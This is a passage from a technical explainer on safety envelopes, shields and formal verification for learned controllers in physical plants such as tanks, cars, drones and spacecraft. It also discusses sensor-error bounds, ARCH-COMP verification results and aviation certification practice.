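Their other example, a simulated chemical plant, is closer to the two tanks. It has ten production units, each with a storage tank that must hold less than 50 litres. The agents can open and close the flows into their own tanks but cannot stop the flows out. Two units supply consumers and must never run empty. One of them cannot guarantee this alone, because its external supplier may not cover the demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required every unit to guarantee that it would not run empty, although the original requirement applied only to those two.

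| | Car platoon | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute the shields | 6.5 seconds | under 1 second |
| Lowest cost, separate shielded agents | 26,435 | 172 |
| Cost, one shielded controller for all units | slightly below 71,871 | 292 |
| Lowest cost, agents without shields | 16,854 | 291 |

Random driving behind the shields had a cost of 71,871, where lower is better. The best unshielded agents beat the shielded ones in the platoon by driving very close together and risking a crash. Most unshielded training runs did much worse. Brorholt and colleagues saw no safety violations by shielded agents.

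The separate agents also trained one after another, each starting only once the agents that affect it had finished, so that it met the same conditions in training as in operation. In the chemical plant, the shields made this possible by preventing any unit from running empty. The two units that supply consumers therefore did not depend on how the others behaved and could train first. Replacing one agent later would leave the safety guarantee intact, but agents that had trained with the old one in place might perform worse.

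Someone still has to find suitable guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art", and there must be an order without circular dependencies. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) removes the need for an order by certifying a set of guarantees all at once.

They also show that treating the other agents as universal controllers can rule out safe actions. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. If each shield must account for anything the other agent might do, both agents are restricted to 0. If a shield instead holds agent 2 to 0, agent 1 is free to choose 1. The same would apply to two tanks that share a drain pipe that can carry only one tank's flow.

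During training, a selection algorithm chooses among sets of promises that have already passed certification, so a poor choice can reduce the reward but not safety. Certification needs an exact finite model of the plant, and Adalat and colleagues note that bisimulation can provide one.

### Training behind an envelope

A controller that trains behind an envelope may come to rely on it. The safety proof covers such a controller, but the controller's behaviour matters if the plant departs from its model. If the controller lets the level rise to just below the threshold, an unexpected inflow of 0.4 metres per second can cause an overflow before the next check. With the same inflow, water at 5 m would take 10 seconds to reach the limit, which gives the envelope time to respond.

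*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes action aliasing, one way reliance can arise. At 8.9 m, for example, the tank's barrier filter cuts proposals of both 0.15 and 0.3 metres per second to 0.1. Both proposals earn the same reward, so training does not favour the smaller one. The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction.

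Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effect of such a penalty on simulated drones. The drones had to follow a figure of eight slightly larger than the area they were allowed to use, so the task pushed them against the boundary. The highest possible score was 250.

| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
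| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a light penalty, the drones could hardly perform the task once the filter was removed. With a heavier penalty, removing the filter did not change their average score. But all the controllers, even those with the heaviest penalty, broke the safety limits without it. A controller that performs well without the filter can therefore still need it for safety.

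Hamilton and colleagues' docking experiments show the same difference. In one configuration, agents that had trained behind a filter without a penalty docked in 85% of trials with the filter and 83% without it. They did not depend on the filter to dock, but without it they broke a speed limit in about 155 of 230 steps per trial.

These experiments also suggest that controllers operate near the boundary because the reward gives them no reason to avoid it, not because of the envelope itself. The same agents triggered the filter in 69% of steps when it was on. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty triggered it in 60% of steps when Hamilton and colleagues switched it on for testing. With a small penalty during training, the average fell to about one intervention per trial, whether or not the agents had trained behind the filter.

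Some researchers want the controller to make use of its filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains and operates robots with the same learned filter, which teaches them to avoid strategies that trigger needless corrections. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers that also decide how long to wait before their next command. Controllers trained with a safety shield needed fewer commands, by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, because the shield let them wait longer.

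*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains controllers to reproduce the filter's corrections so they can run without it. For one type of simulated robot, only two controller variants collided in the training scenes, and both had trained without this step. The test covered 100 episodes per controller, so it provides evidence of good behaviour but does not certify the controllers.

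Even a controller trained perfectly behind a safety envelope still needs the envelope. At 8.8 m, the tank's envelope closes the valve whether the controller proposes "open" or "close". Both proposals earn the same reward, so a controller that is optimal in the sense of Oh and colleagues may propose either. Without the envelope, the tank could then overflow.

A penalty for interventions would teach the controller to propose "close" at that level, but it would not necessarily keep the water far from the limit. In the car platoon, agents were penalized for the distance to the car ahead, so they had to learn to drive at the smallest safe gap. A tank controller rewarded for high levels would likewise hold the water just below the threshold. Operators who want more distance from the limit under every controller have to build it into the envelope. A threshold of 8.2 m would keep the water below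 8.5 m but reduce the learned controller's range by half a metre.

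## When the envelope does not know the true state

The tank's envelope closes the valve at 8.7 m and opens it at 1.2 m, and the proof assumes that the envelope reads the true level. Suppose the level sensor can be wrong by up to 0.2 m in either direction. A reading just under 8.7 m can mean a true level of almost 8.9 m. If the envelope admits "open", the water can reach almost 9.2 m before the next check.

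Moving both thresholds inwards by the sensor error restores the proof. With the upper threshold at 8.5 m, any reading below it means a level below 8.7 m, so the water stays below 9 m for the next second. With the lower threshold at 1.4 m, any reading above it means a level above 1.2 m, from which the water cannot fall to 1 m in a second. The learned controller's range shrinks from 7.5 m to 7.1 m. The fallback needs no change because it switches at 5 m, far enough from both limits that it would keep the tank safe even with sensor errors of 3.7 m.

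### Acting on every possible state

The adjusted thresholds are a simple case of the earlier rule that a command must be viable in every state the plant might be in. The plant model can narrow this set of states more than the latest reading alone can. For example, a reading of 8.5 m means the level is between 8.3 and 8.7 m. After a second with the valve closed, the level must be between 8.1 and 8.6 m. If the next reading is 8.55 m, that reading alone would allow levels up to 8.75 m and rule out "open". But only levels between 8.35 and 8.6 m fit both readings, so the envelope can admit "open".

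Wan and colleagues point out that shrinking the set of possible states can add permitted commands but never remove any. A poor sensor with a correct error bound therefore makes a sound envelope more restrictive, but not less safe.

Sets of states also work with the abstractions from earlier sections. A feedback refinement relation assumes that the envelope can determine which abstract state the plant is in, but a noisy reading near the border of two half-metre cells could come from either one. *Abstraction-Based Output-Feedback Control with State-Based Specifications* (Schmuck, 2021) extends these relations to controllers that receive only outputs. *On Abstraction-Based Controller Design With Output Feedback* (2020) describes the standard construction, in which each abstract state is a set of plant states that the observations cannot distinguish. The number of such sets can grow exponentially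 with the number of plant states, but for the sampled tank, with its 161 safe blocks, only the 13,041 unbroken ranges of blocks matter.

If no command is safe in every possible state, the fallback takes over, so it has to work in all of those states. The tank's fallback reads the same sensor as the envelope. If the sensor fails completely, the range of possible levels keeps growing until neither valve position is safe for all of them.

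Some sensor errors have no firm limit, and the set then contains the true state only with a certain probability. Wan and colleagues warn against calculating this probability separately for each quantity. If an envelope tracks 13 independent quantities, each with a 95% interval, all 13 contain their true values only 51% of the time. For normally distributed errors, a joint 95% guarantee needs intervals of about 2.89 standard deviations on each side instead of 1.96.

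### When a learned system reads the level

A car has no gauge for the distance to a pedestrian, so it usually estimates the distance from camera images with a neural network. Suppose the tank similarly has a camera instead of a level sensor, and a network estimates the water level from the images. The envelope's rules are still non-learned, but their input now comes from a learned network. The network might be accurate to 0.2 m on every test image and still be wrong by 4 m when sunlight reflects off the water.

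With the universal controller, the proof did not need to describe the learned controller, but the same approach fails for perception. A "universal sensor" that might report any level at any time would be as useless to the envelope as a sensor that has failed completely. The proof therefore needs a bound on the errors of the learned perception component.

The learned controller often uses the same camera as the envelope. Suppose a reflection makes a level of 8.9 m look like 4.9 m. A controller with a target of 5 m proposes "open", and the envelope admits it. The fallback would open the valve too, because 4.9 m is below its switching level.

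A risk estimate that ignores such common-cause failures can be far too low. Suppose the controller proposes a dangerous command at one check in a thousand, and the envelope misjudges the level equally often. With one check per second, the errors coincide about every 12 days if they are independent, but about every 17 minutes if the same reflections cause both. The proof for arbitrary controllers doesn't assume independence, because it uses only the envelope's error rate.

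A second camera may not help much. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that shared training data can also make components fail together, so two networks trained without examples of reflections may both misread one. For this reason, Gao and colleagues recommend testing safeguards together as well as individually. A mechanical float that closes the valve at 8.7 m would not share this fault.

### When two states look alike

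Wan and colleagues' second theorem concerns two states, *x* and *x*′, and a command that is viable in *x* but not in *x*′. Three numbers describe the situation:

- ᾱ is an upper bound on the probability that the envelope certifies a non-viable command in *x*′.
- β is an upper bound on the probability that it withholds the viable command in *x*.
- δ measures how well the observations distinguish the two states. It is their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to the same event. It is 0 if the observations look exactly alike and 1 if they always tell the states apart.

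The theorem states that

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof compares *x* and *x*′. The envelope admits the command with probability at least 1 − β in *x*, and with probability at most ᾱ in *x*′, because admitting it there is an error. The envelope's decision depends only on the observations, so these two probabilities can differ by at most δ. Therefore 1 − β ≤ ᾱ + δ.

Suppose glare produces the same white image at 4.9 m and at 8.9 m, so δ is 0. If the envelope may wrongly admit "open" at 8.9 m in at most 1% of cases, it must refuse "open" at 4.9 m in at least 99%, even though opening the valve there is harmless.

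The theorem also shows that the tank's new threshold is as good as possible for a single reading. Suppose all sensor errors between −0.2 and 0.2 m are equally likely. At a level of 8.5 m, the readings range from 8.3 to 8.7 m. At a level just above 8.7 m, where "open" is no longer viable, they range from about 8.5 to 8.9 m. Half of each range overlaps with the other, so δ is about 0.5. An envelope that never wrongly admits "open" must refuse it at least half the time at 8.5 m, and a threshold of 8.5 m refuses it half the time. Accepting a 5% risk of wrongly admitting "open" would reduce the refusals only to 45%.

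More readings can help if their errors are independent. If two levels are 0.1 m apart and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, Wan and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound on δ of 0.25 with one reading and 0.5 with four. But more readings cannot distinguish states that always produce the same observations.

*Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026), a companion paper, argues that seeing part of the relevant state may not be enough either. Suppose a rule limits the combined water in two tanks, but only the first has a sensor. Enough readings can reliably distinguish both tanks being low from both being high, because the first tank's level differs. But they cannot certify that the total is within the limit, because the second tank could hold any amount.

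The theorem still allows safe operation. Engineers can sometimes rule out the dangerous state in advance, for example with an overflow pipe that keeps the water below 8.6 m. The envelope can also issue a command that is safe in both states. In the glare example, it could close the valve for 19 seconds, after which the water might be close to 1 m if it started at 4.9 m. If no command is safe in both states, the only option left is the fallback.

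### A verifiable detector beside the learned one

Giving the envelope a simpler detector reduces its dependence on learned perception. Perception Simplex, the predecessor of the design in *Synergistic Simplex*, does this for cars. A learned system drives while a separate safety layer looks for obstacles by grouping points from a laser scanner. This method will always detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the algorithm. With illustrative values of 0.01 and 0.2 m, it would detect an obstacle 1 m tall from up to 80 m away. The detection range sets the maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car.

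The safety layer cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it often stops for harmless ones. The newer design lets it use the learned system's lane detection. In general, it may use a learned output only if that output neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. If the output fed into the detector, one fault could defeat both layers.

In simulation, the learned system alone hit an undetected obstacle in its lane in all ten runs, and both Simplex designs stopped in time in all ten. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car completed its route in one run out of ten with Perception Simplex and in seven with the newer design. In a separate simulation, the safety layer also sent the obstacle's location to the planner, and the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

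The guarantee is worst-case, but it covers only stationary obstacles and faults in the learned obstacle detector. Lane detection and obstacle detection use the same sensor data, so a sensor fault could affect both. The analysis excludes this case by assuming that no sensor fails. If a dirty lens made the learned system miss an obstacle and also shifted its estimate of the lane, the safety layer might place the obstacle in the next lane and only ease off the throttle, whereas Perception Simplex would have braked.

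*Synergistic Simplex* accepts a higher risk than Perception Simplex when both functions fail. If each fault has a 50% chance of spreading to each dependent component, the car fails in 50% of these cases with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 75% with no safety layer. The experiments did not test this case because they assumed correct lane detection.

### Correcting the learned estimate

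In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) keep the learned perception and correct its output. They start with a car that would be safe with an ideal observer, one whose output is always correct. They trained another network on 5,000 pairs of true states and learned estimates to list the states that could have produced each estimate. At each step, their method takes the most dangerous state on the list, computes what the ideal observer would report in that state, and passes the result to the controller.

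The 54 simulated driving scenarios had different roads, weather and controllers. All were safe with the ideal observer, but only 9 were safe with the learned perception alone. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased the average driving time by only 2.8%.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car is always safe if the list always includes the true state. In tests on new data, the list included the true state 91.2% of the time, and they attribute the 12 remaining failures to its absence from the list.

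The proof also needs a ranking of states by danger in which any command that is safe in one state is also safe in every less dangerous state. If the tank only had to avoid overflowing, higher levels would rank as more dangerous. With both an upper and a lower limit, no ranking works, because a level of 8.9 m requires "close" and one of 1.1 m requires "open". The same problem arises for a car that can leave its lane on either side.

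### Filters with bounds on the state error

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) protects a filter against tampering with the camera image. It assumes an attacker can change each pixel by at most a fixed amount. At every step, a verification program computes bounds on what the perception network could have output for the original image. Widening these bounds by the network's ordinary error gives a box that contains the true state. The filter admits a command if it is safe from every state in the box, and otherwise chooses the command with the best worst-case outcome.

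In one simulation, tampering made a taxiing aircraft leave the runway when it had no filter, but the aircraft stayed on the runway when the filter was running. The filter's calculation took 0.032 seconds per step, well within the 0.1-second control period. For a short stretch, the box of possible positions extended past the runway's edge. A full right turn was still the correct response, because it moved the aircraft towards safety from every position in the box.

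The proof depends on a shared safe direction, which does not exist if the tank's level could be either 1.1 m or 8.9 m. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) describes a similar difficulty when it is unclear which way to steer round an obstacle. In that case, filters that account for every possible state become too cautious, while filters that use a single estimate tend to allow collisions as the estimation error grows.

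Rober and colleagues' guarantee covers every attack within the assumed limit. But the limit on the network's ordinary error comes from calibration after training, so an unfamiliar reflection could still leave the true state outside the box.

Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, use a statistical bound instead. Their filter accounts for the current uncertainty and how it will change as the plant moves and new measurements arrive. In a simulated pursuit, the vehicle being chased collided with its pursuer in 25% to 31% of runs without a filter. A filter that treated the estimate as the true state reduced this by only about one percentage point. Paudel and Borquez's filter reduced it to between 0.1% and 2.5%, but intervened in at least 91% of runs.

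With the usual margin of three standard deviations, the true state has at least a 98.9% probability of being safe at any given moment. This assumes the errors are normally distributed and the filter estimates their size correctly. The bound does not cover a whole run. If errors at different checks were independent, it would allow up to a 49% chance of at least one violation in a minute of one-second checks.

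Part of this filter is learned. Paudel and Borquez approximated the recoverable set with a neural network because the problem has too many variables to compute it on a conventional grid. The approximation agreed well with a grid calculation on a simpler version of the pursuit problem, but the proof does not cover the network's errors.

In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) bound the estimation error over a whole run using conformal prediction, which sets error limits from past data without assuming a particular distribution. They recorded the largest estimation error in each of 500 simulated runs and took the 476th smallest as their limit. A new run from the same process stays within that limit at every sampling time with at least 95% probability. They also allow for error growth between samples. If their bounds on this growth and on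 the estimator's behaviour are correct, the plant stays safe for the full five seconds with the same probability.

| Method | Kind of bound | What it covers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank with adjusted thresholds | worst-case | all future time | the sensor error never exceeds 0.2 m |
| Perception Simplex | worst-case | missed stationary obstacles | the sensors work and the car keeps to the speed limit |
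| Miao and colleagues | worst-case | all future time | the list always includes the true state |
| Rober and colleagues | worst-case | all future time | the limits on tampering and network error hold |
| Paudel and Borquez | statistical | each moment separately | the errors are normally distributed and their size is known |
| Jahanshahi and Chen | statistical | one run of fixed length | new runs resemble the calibration runs |

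The last condition in the table can make a guarantee depend on the learned controller. Jahanshahi and Chen calibrated with the same controller and filter they later used. Wan and colleagues object that such a calibration alone does not cover other controllers. In the tank, for instance, another controller might open the valve more often and cause waves that disturb the level reading.

In Jahanshahi and Chen's own example, the commands affect the true state and the estimate equally, so they cancel out of the error. The limit on the estimation error would therefore still hold for a different controller, as long as the sensor noise and disturbances stayed the same. For the tank with waves, engineers would have to recalibrate after every controller update or find an error limit that holds however the valve moves.

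## Verifying the learned controller directly

An engineer who has the trained network's weights can try to prove that the network keeps the plant safe without an envelope. The usual method is to compute the set of states that the network and plant could reach together, or an over-approximation of that set, and check that it contains no unsafe states.

### Pushing a range of levels through the loop

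Unlike a simulation, which follows one starting level, a reachability tool follows a whole range at once. At each control step, the tool computes the commands the network could send for any level in the range and the levels those commands could lead to. It then repeats the calculation from the new range.

Suppose the tank's valve can open partway, and once a second the controller sets the rate *u* at which the level changes. (This again ignores variations in pressure and demand.) A tiny network with two neurons steers the water towards 5 m:

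*a* = max(0, *h* − 5), *b* = max(0, 5 − *h*), *u* = 0.05(*b* − *a*).

Many neural networks consist of neurons of this kind, called ReLUs. At 6 m, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the level falls by 5 cm in the next second. From any level, the distance to 5 m shrinks by 5% per step.

The simplest tool tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. If the level starts anywhere between 4 and 6 m, the calculation is:

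1. *h* − 5 is between −1 and 1, so *a* is between 0 and 1, and so is *b*.
2. *b* − *a* is between −1 and 1, so *u* is between −0.05 and 0.05.
3. The next level, *h* + *u*, is between 3.95 and 6.05 m.

The computed range has grown, although the real one has shrunk to between 4.05 and 5.95 m. The bounds on *u* are exact. The error comes from step 3, which combines the highest level with the highest command, although the network never sends that command at that level. The computed range widens by 5% every second. After 29 seconds it extends past both 1 m and 9 m and the proof fails, even though the real water level is within 23 cm of 5 m by then.

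A better tool tracks how the command depends on the level, for example by enclosing each neuron's output between two straight lines. For levels between 4 and 6 m, *a* lies between (*h* − 5)/2 and (*h* − 5)/2 + ½, and *b* lies between (5 − *h*)/2 and (5 − *h*)/2 + ½, so *u* is within 0.025 of −0.05(*h* − 5). When the tool adds this to *h*, it pairs high levels with negative commands, and the next level lies between 4.025 and 5.975 m. The computed range now shrinks by 2.5% per second.

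The remaining error comes from each neuron's corner at 5 m. Splitting the range there removes the error, because *a* is always 0 and *b* is exactly 5 − *h* between 4 and 5 m. Larger networks have many such corners in many dimensions, so a tool may have to split the starting set into hundreds of pieces and analyse each one.

For most plants, verification must also enclose the motion between commands, since the plant can reach an unsafe state between two control steps. Tools often compute this enclosure as a polynomial plus an error interval. The error from the plant analysis then enters the network analysis at the next step, which passes its own error back to the plant analysis.

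### From Verisig to the 2026 competition

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) turned the network into a hybrid automaton, so the network didn't need a separate verification method. Its neurons used the sigmoid σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) instead of ReLUs. For a fixed input *x*, *g*(*t*) = σ(*tx*) starts at 0.5, follows the differential equation d*g*/d*t* = *xg*(1 − *g*), and equals σ(*x*) at *t* = 1. Each neuron can therefore become a continuous variable that evolves for one unit of artificial time, and each layer can become a mode. *Verisig* composed this automaton with the plant's and gave the result to an existing reachability tool.

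Ivanov and colleagues presented Verisig as the first method to verify a plant together with a deep neural network controller. In one test, a network with two layers of 16 neurons drove an underpowered car up a hill. They divided the starting positions into 13 intervals and proved for 12 of them that the car would reach the top with a reward of at least 90. The 12 proofs took about three hours in total. The proof failed for the last interval, and a simulation from its far end earned only 88, so the car does not always earn 90 from that interval.

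ARCH-COMP is a yearly "friendly competition" that tests newer tools on shared benchmarks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the eighth round for neural-network controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. CROWN-Reach and immrax enclose neurons between straight lines, as in the tank example. CORA and JuliaReach use shapes called zonotopes, which can also record how quantities depend on each other.

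The networks were small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The cruise-control network, for example, has five layers of 20 neurons and sends a command every 0.1 seconds. It must keep a safe distance for 5 seconds when the car in front brakes suddenly.

| Benchmark | Property to prove | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | safe distance for 5 s | all four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
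| Airplane | position and angles within limits for 2 s | three tools found a violation, in 2 to 7 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | angles and speeds within limits for 1 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 67 s and JuliaReach in 14 min; CORA could not decide |
| Quadrotor | reach a set height and stay there, within 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min; JuliaReach could not decide |
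| CartPole | pole upright and cart centred from 8 to 10 s | CORA proved it in 227 s, but only for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | speed within a distance-dependent limit for 40 s | no tool proved it for the full starting set |

For each of the other six benchmarks, at least one tool found a proof or a counterexample. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the tools used fixed rules for the pilot's response and did not cover every possible one. The results hardly changed from 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some benchmarks.

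The two hardest benchmarks show how over-approximation grows. The CartPole network sends 500 commands in 10 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this many steps makes the computed sets too large. CORA succeeded only when the starting range of each of the four variables was cut to 40%, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. For the docking spacecraft, CORA's computed set exploded even though its simulations looked stable. JuliaReach could prove the property when the range of starting velocities was halved. Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit, which is a nonlinear function of position.

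Training can make a network much easier to verify. The competition included two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA needed 412 seconds for the one trained ordinarily but only 2.3 seconds for the one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

A proof also depends on how the tool models the connection between network and plant. On the single-pendulum benchmark, three tools proved that the controller meets its specification, while immrax found a violation. The two results are compatible because immrax models the network as acting continuously, whereas the benchmark's network acts every 0.05 seconds.

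### An abstraction between network and plant

All these proofs cover only a limited period of the system's operation, and the longest any tool reached for a full starting set was 20 seconds. An inductive invariant would remove this limit. With the tank's original two-position valve, the natural candidate is the range from 1 to 9 m. The engineer has to prove that from any level in this range, the network's next command leads to a level that is also in the range.

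General-purpose solvers struggle with this statement because it contains the whole network, and network verifiers usually cannot express the plant. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, therefore place a simpler condition between the two, which they call a bridge. The proof then has two parts:

- at every level in the range, the network's command satisfies the bridge;
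- every level and command that satisfy the bridge lead to another level in the range.

A network verifier can check the part about the network, and a general solver can check the part about the plant. This is the non-circular assume-guarantee rule, where the bridge is the network's specification.

For the tank, a suitable bridge requires "open" at 1.2 m or less and "close" at 8.7 m or more, and allows either command in between. These are the envelope's rules, and the envelope's proof already establishes the part about the plant. The envelope forces the network's commands to satisfy the bridge, while direct verification has to prove that they already do.

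The bridge must depend on both the level and the command. A condition on the command alone, such as "open or close", would allow "open" at 8.9 m.

Zhou and Tripakis's program finds a bridge automatically. It starts with the whole candidate range as one piece, bounds the network's commands there, and uses the solver to check whether every outcome stays in the range. If some outcomes might leave, the program splits the piece and repeats these steps on each part. If every outcome from a piece leaves the range, the candidate is not inductive. The program may keep splitting forever, but it finished in all of their experiments.

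The experiments used networks that steer an object through a two-dimensional maze. A general solver given the undivided statement took 52 seconds for a network with two layers of 32 neurons and 20 minutes for one with two layers of 56. It timed out after an hour on every larger network. The compositional method took between 0.4 and 3 seconds for each of the nine networks, the largest of which had two layers of 1,024 neurons. It proved the invariant for eight networks and disproved it for the ninth. With noise in the object's movement, it proved all nine cases in at most 5.2 seconds each.

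The speed-up looks smaller against specialised tools. Zhou and Tripakis report that NNV, one such tool, analysed 50 steps of the largest noise-free maze controller in a few seconds, although its result covered only those steps and it failed on some other cases. Their own method needs a user-supplied candidate invariant and checks the plant only at control steps. It also halves every dimension when it splits a piece, so one split gives four pieces in the maze but would give 4,096 for the quadrotor's 12 variables.

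### Turning a failed proof into a repair

If a proof fails, retraining the network may fix one fault and introduce another. In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues introduced ReachECO, which uses the failed proof to change the controller only where necessary. It works on controllers that divide the states into finitely many cells and send one fixed command in each. Such a controller can still learn in much the same way as a neural network. Since the command in each cell is known exactly, only the plant's motion needs an over-approximation.

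The procedure works as follows:

1. Compute the reachable states until some piece could become unsafe or could no longer avoid danger.
2. Search for other commands that would keep that piece safe.
3. If there are none, go back one control step and search for commands that stay safe for one step longer.
4. Once every failure has a safe continuation, choose one command per cell that satisfies all of them, preferably close to the original.
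5. Run the verification again from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Going back is necessary because the command that caused a failure may have come several steps earlier, as in a tank with a slow valve.

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always terminates and that any controller it returns is certified safe. ReachECO also finds a repair whenever one exists among the commands it searches, as long as the over-approximation is precise enough to certify the repair and the solver does not time out.

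| Task | Controllers | Time per controller | Cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 | 19 s on average | 12.6% on average |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 | 15 to 65 min | 5, 0 and 3,309 |
| Car avoiding two obstacles | 1 | 42 s | 39 |

The cruise-control certificates have no time limit. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. Kresse and colleagues gave both ReachECO and retraining on the failures the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable. ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed 8% of the cells, while retraining took 25 seconds and changed 97%.

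The docking proofs cover more than 850 control steps, until the spacecraft has docked. They also start from a larger region than the competition's. However, they apply to controllers that Kresse and colleagues trained themselves. The competition's docking network is a different kind of controller and remains unverified.

In the obstacle task, the original controller was safe in all 1,000 simulated runs, but verification found a possible collision after three steps. The simulated runs almost never visited some of the repaired cells. The repairs there may have removed rare but real failures, or responded to false alarms.

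Kresse and colleagues liken a repaired controller to a shield compiled into the controller in advance. The repaired controller overrides the original commands in certain cells and needs no safety calculation or fallback during operation, but it cannot respond if the plant departs from its model.

### Learned simulation relations

Learning can also produce part of the proof. In *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024) train two networks to move a controller from one system to another, for example from a simulator to a real vehicle, without losing its guarantees. The first network classifies pairs of states, one from each system, as related or unrelated. The second translates each command for the original system into a command for the new one.

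If the relation is a valid approximate simulation with precision ε, the method works for any controller designed for the original system, and a safety proof for that controller with a margin of ε also holds for the new system.

Good results in training do not establish that the relation is valid, so Nadali and colleagues require the conditions to hold with a margin at every point of a finite grid. They extend the guarantee to the states between grid points using bounds on how sharply the systems and networks can change. They say this removes the need for separate verification afterwards, but checking the conditions is itself a form of verification, and its reliability depends on those bounds.

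The grid covers pairs of states, so it grows with the combined number of variables. Two systems with four variables each and ten grid points per variable could need up to 100 million points. The method also does not show that the original controller is safe, so if that controller floods the simulated tank, the translated version may flood the real one.

### Direct verification or an envelope

Both approaches need a plant model and a bound on sensor errors. Beyond that, their requirements are quite different.

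| | Direct verification | Safety envelope |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers must also know | the network's weights | the interface, a fallback and its recoverable set |
| What the proof covers | one network, from given starting states, often for a limited time | every controller that respects the interface, from every recoverable state, for all time |
| Cost of retraining | a new proof, which may fail | none for safety |
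| Size of the controller | about 1,000 neurons in ARCH-COMP, 2,048 in the maze | no limit |
| What must work during operation | the network | the envelope and fallback |

Direct proofs can cover a narrow range of starting states. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car's initial speed is between 30 and 30.2, whereas the tank's envelope covers every level between its limits. Retraining the controller also requires a new proof. Successful proofs in the competition took from a fraction of a second to nearly an hour, so a controller that keeps changing after approval could easily change again before its new proof is finished.

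However, direct verification can prove things that an envelope cannot. Several competition benchmarks require the plant to reach a goal, and proving that it does so rules out safe but useless behaviour, which an envelope permits. Direct verification can also work for a plant that has no simple fallback, or whose known recoverable set is so small that an envelope would hardly let the learned controller act.

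Engineers can combine the two approaches by checking that the network obeys the envelope's rules. For the tank, they would only have to check that the network's commands respect the two thresholds. This check needs no plant model or time limit, and Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyse larger networks in isolation than in a loop. If the network passes, the envelope never has to change its commands, and leaving the envelope in place keeps the tank safe even if a later version of the network fails.

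### Controllers built on foundation models

Some engineers want to build controllers around foundation models, such as language models, which are large networks trained on broad data. The October 2026 agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that such a model as a whole is the wrong target for a proof, because it is large, its outputs are partly random, and its tasks are too open-ended to specify completely. Safety also depends on how perception, planning and the physical plant interact, which a proof about the model alone would not cover.

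The agenda recommends verifying the parts around the model that engineers can specify exactly. These include the contracts between components and the conversions between representations, such as from a camera image to a statement of the tank's level. The agenda also suggests that engineers need not verify the whole system again after an update if they can show that the new component meets the same contracts as the old one.

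The agenda adds an envelope because design-time proofs and tests cannot anticipate everything a system will meet in an open environment. It puts the foundation model inside a Simplex architecture, where the fallback could be as simple as a drone's routine for hovering in place. Foundation models may help to write the envelope's monitors, but an independent tool has to check the result.

The agenda proposes research but does not test the complete design. Its monitors would often depend on learned perception, so the safety proof would still need a bound on perception errors.

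## How safety standards treat a learned controller behind an envelope

A mathematical proof shows that a conclusion about a model follows from its assumptions, whereas certification is a decision by an authority or assessor to accept the evidence about a product. The proof for the tank assumes that the valve closes on command. No proof would have revealed the missing padlock at Buncefield, so an assessor would also want evidence that the installed valve does close, that the envelope's code uses the 8.7 m threshold, and that the owner will keep testing both.

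Certification does not require a proof, and most certified systems rest on tests, failure analyses and development records. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wants the amount of evidence to be proportionate to a system's effect on safety and operations. An envelope could therefore reduce the evidence that a learned controller needs, but standards differ on by how much.

### The ASTM practice for aircraft

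The standards body ASTM wrote F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), mainly for drones. It describes a Simplex architecture, in which a monitor observes a "complex function" and a switch transfers control to a recovery function. A complex function is any component that has not gone through the accepted aviation design-assurance process, such as a neural network or a car part whose source code the buyer cannot see.

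Under ASTM's run-time assurance practice, the envelope largely replaces evidence about the learned controller, which it treats as a "complex function". Engineers assess what could happen if the complex function failed, and that hazard determines how rigorously they must develop the monitor, switch and recovery function. If the aircraft leaves its limits, ASTM counts this as a failure of the run-time assurance system, whatever the complex function did. ASTM advises designers against using an envelope to make up for a poor complex function, but does not forbid it.

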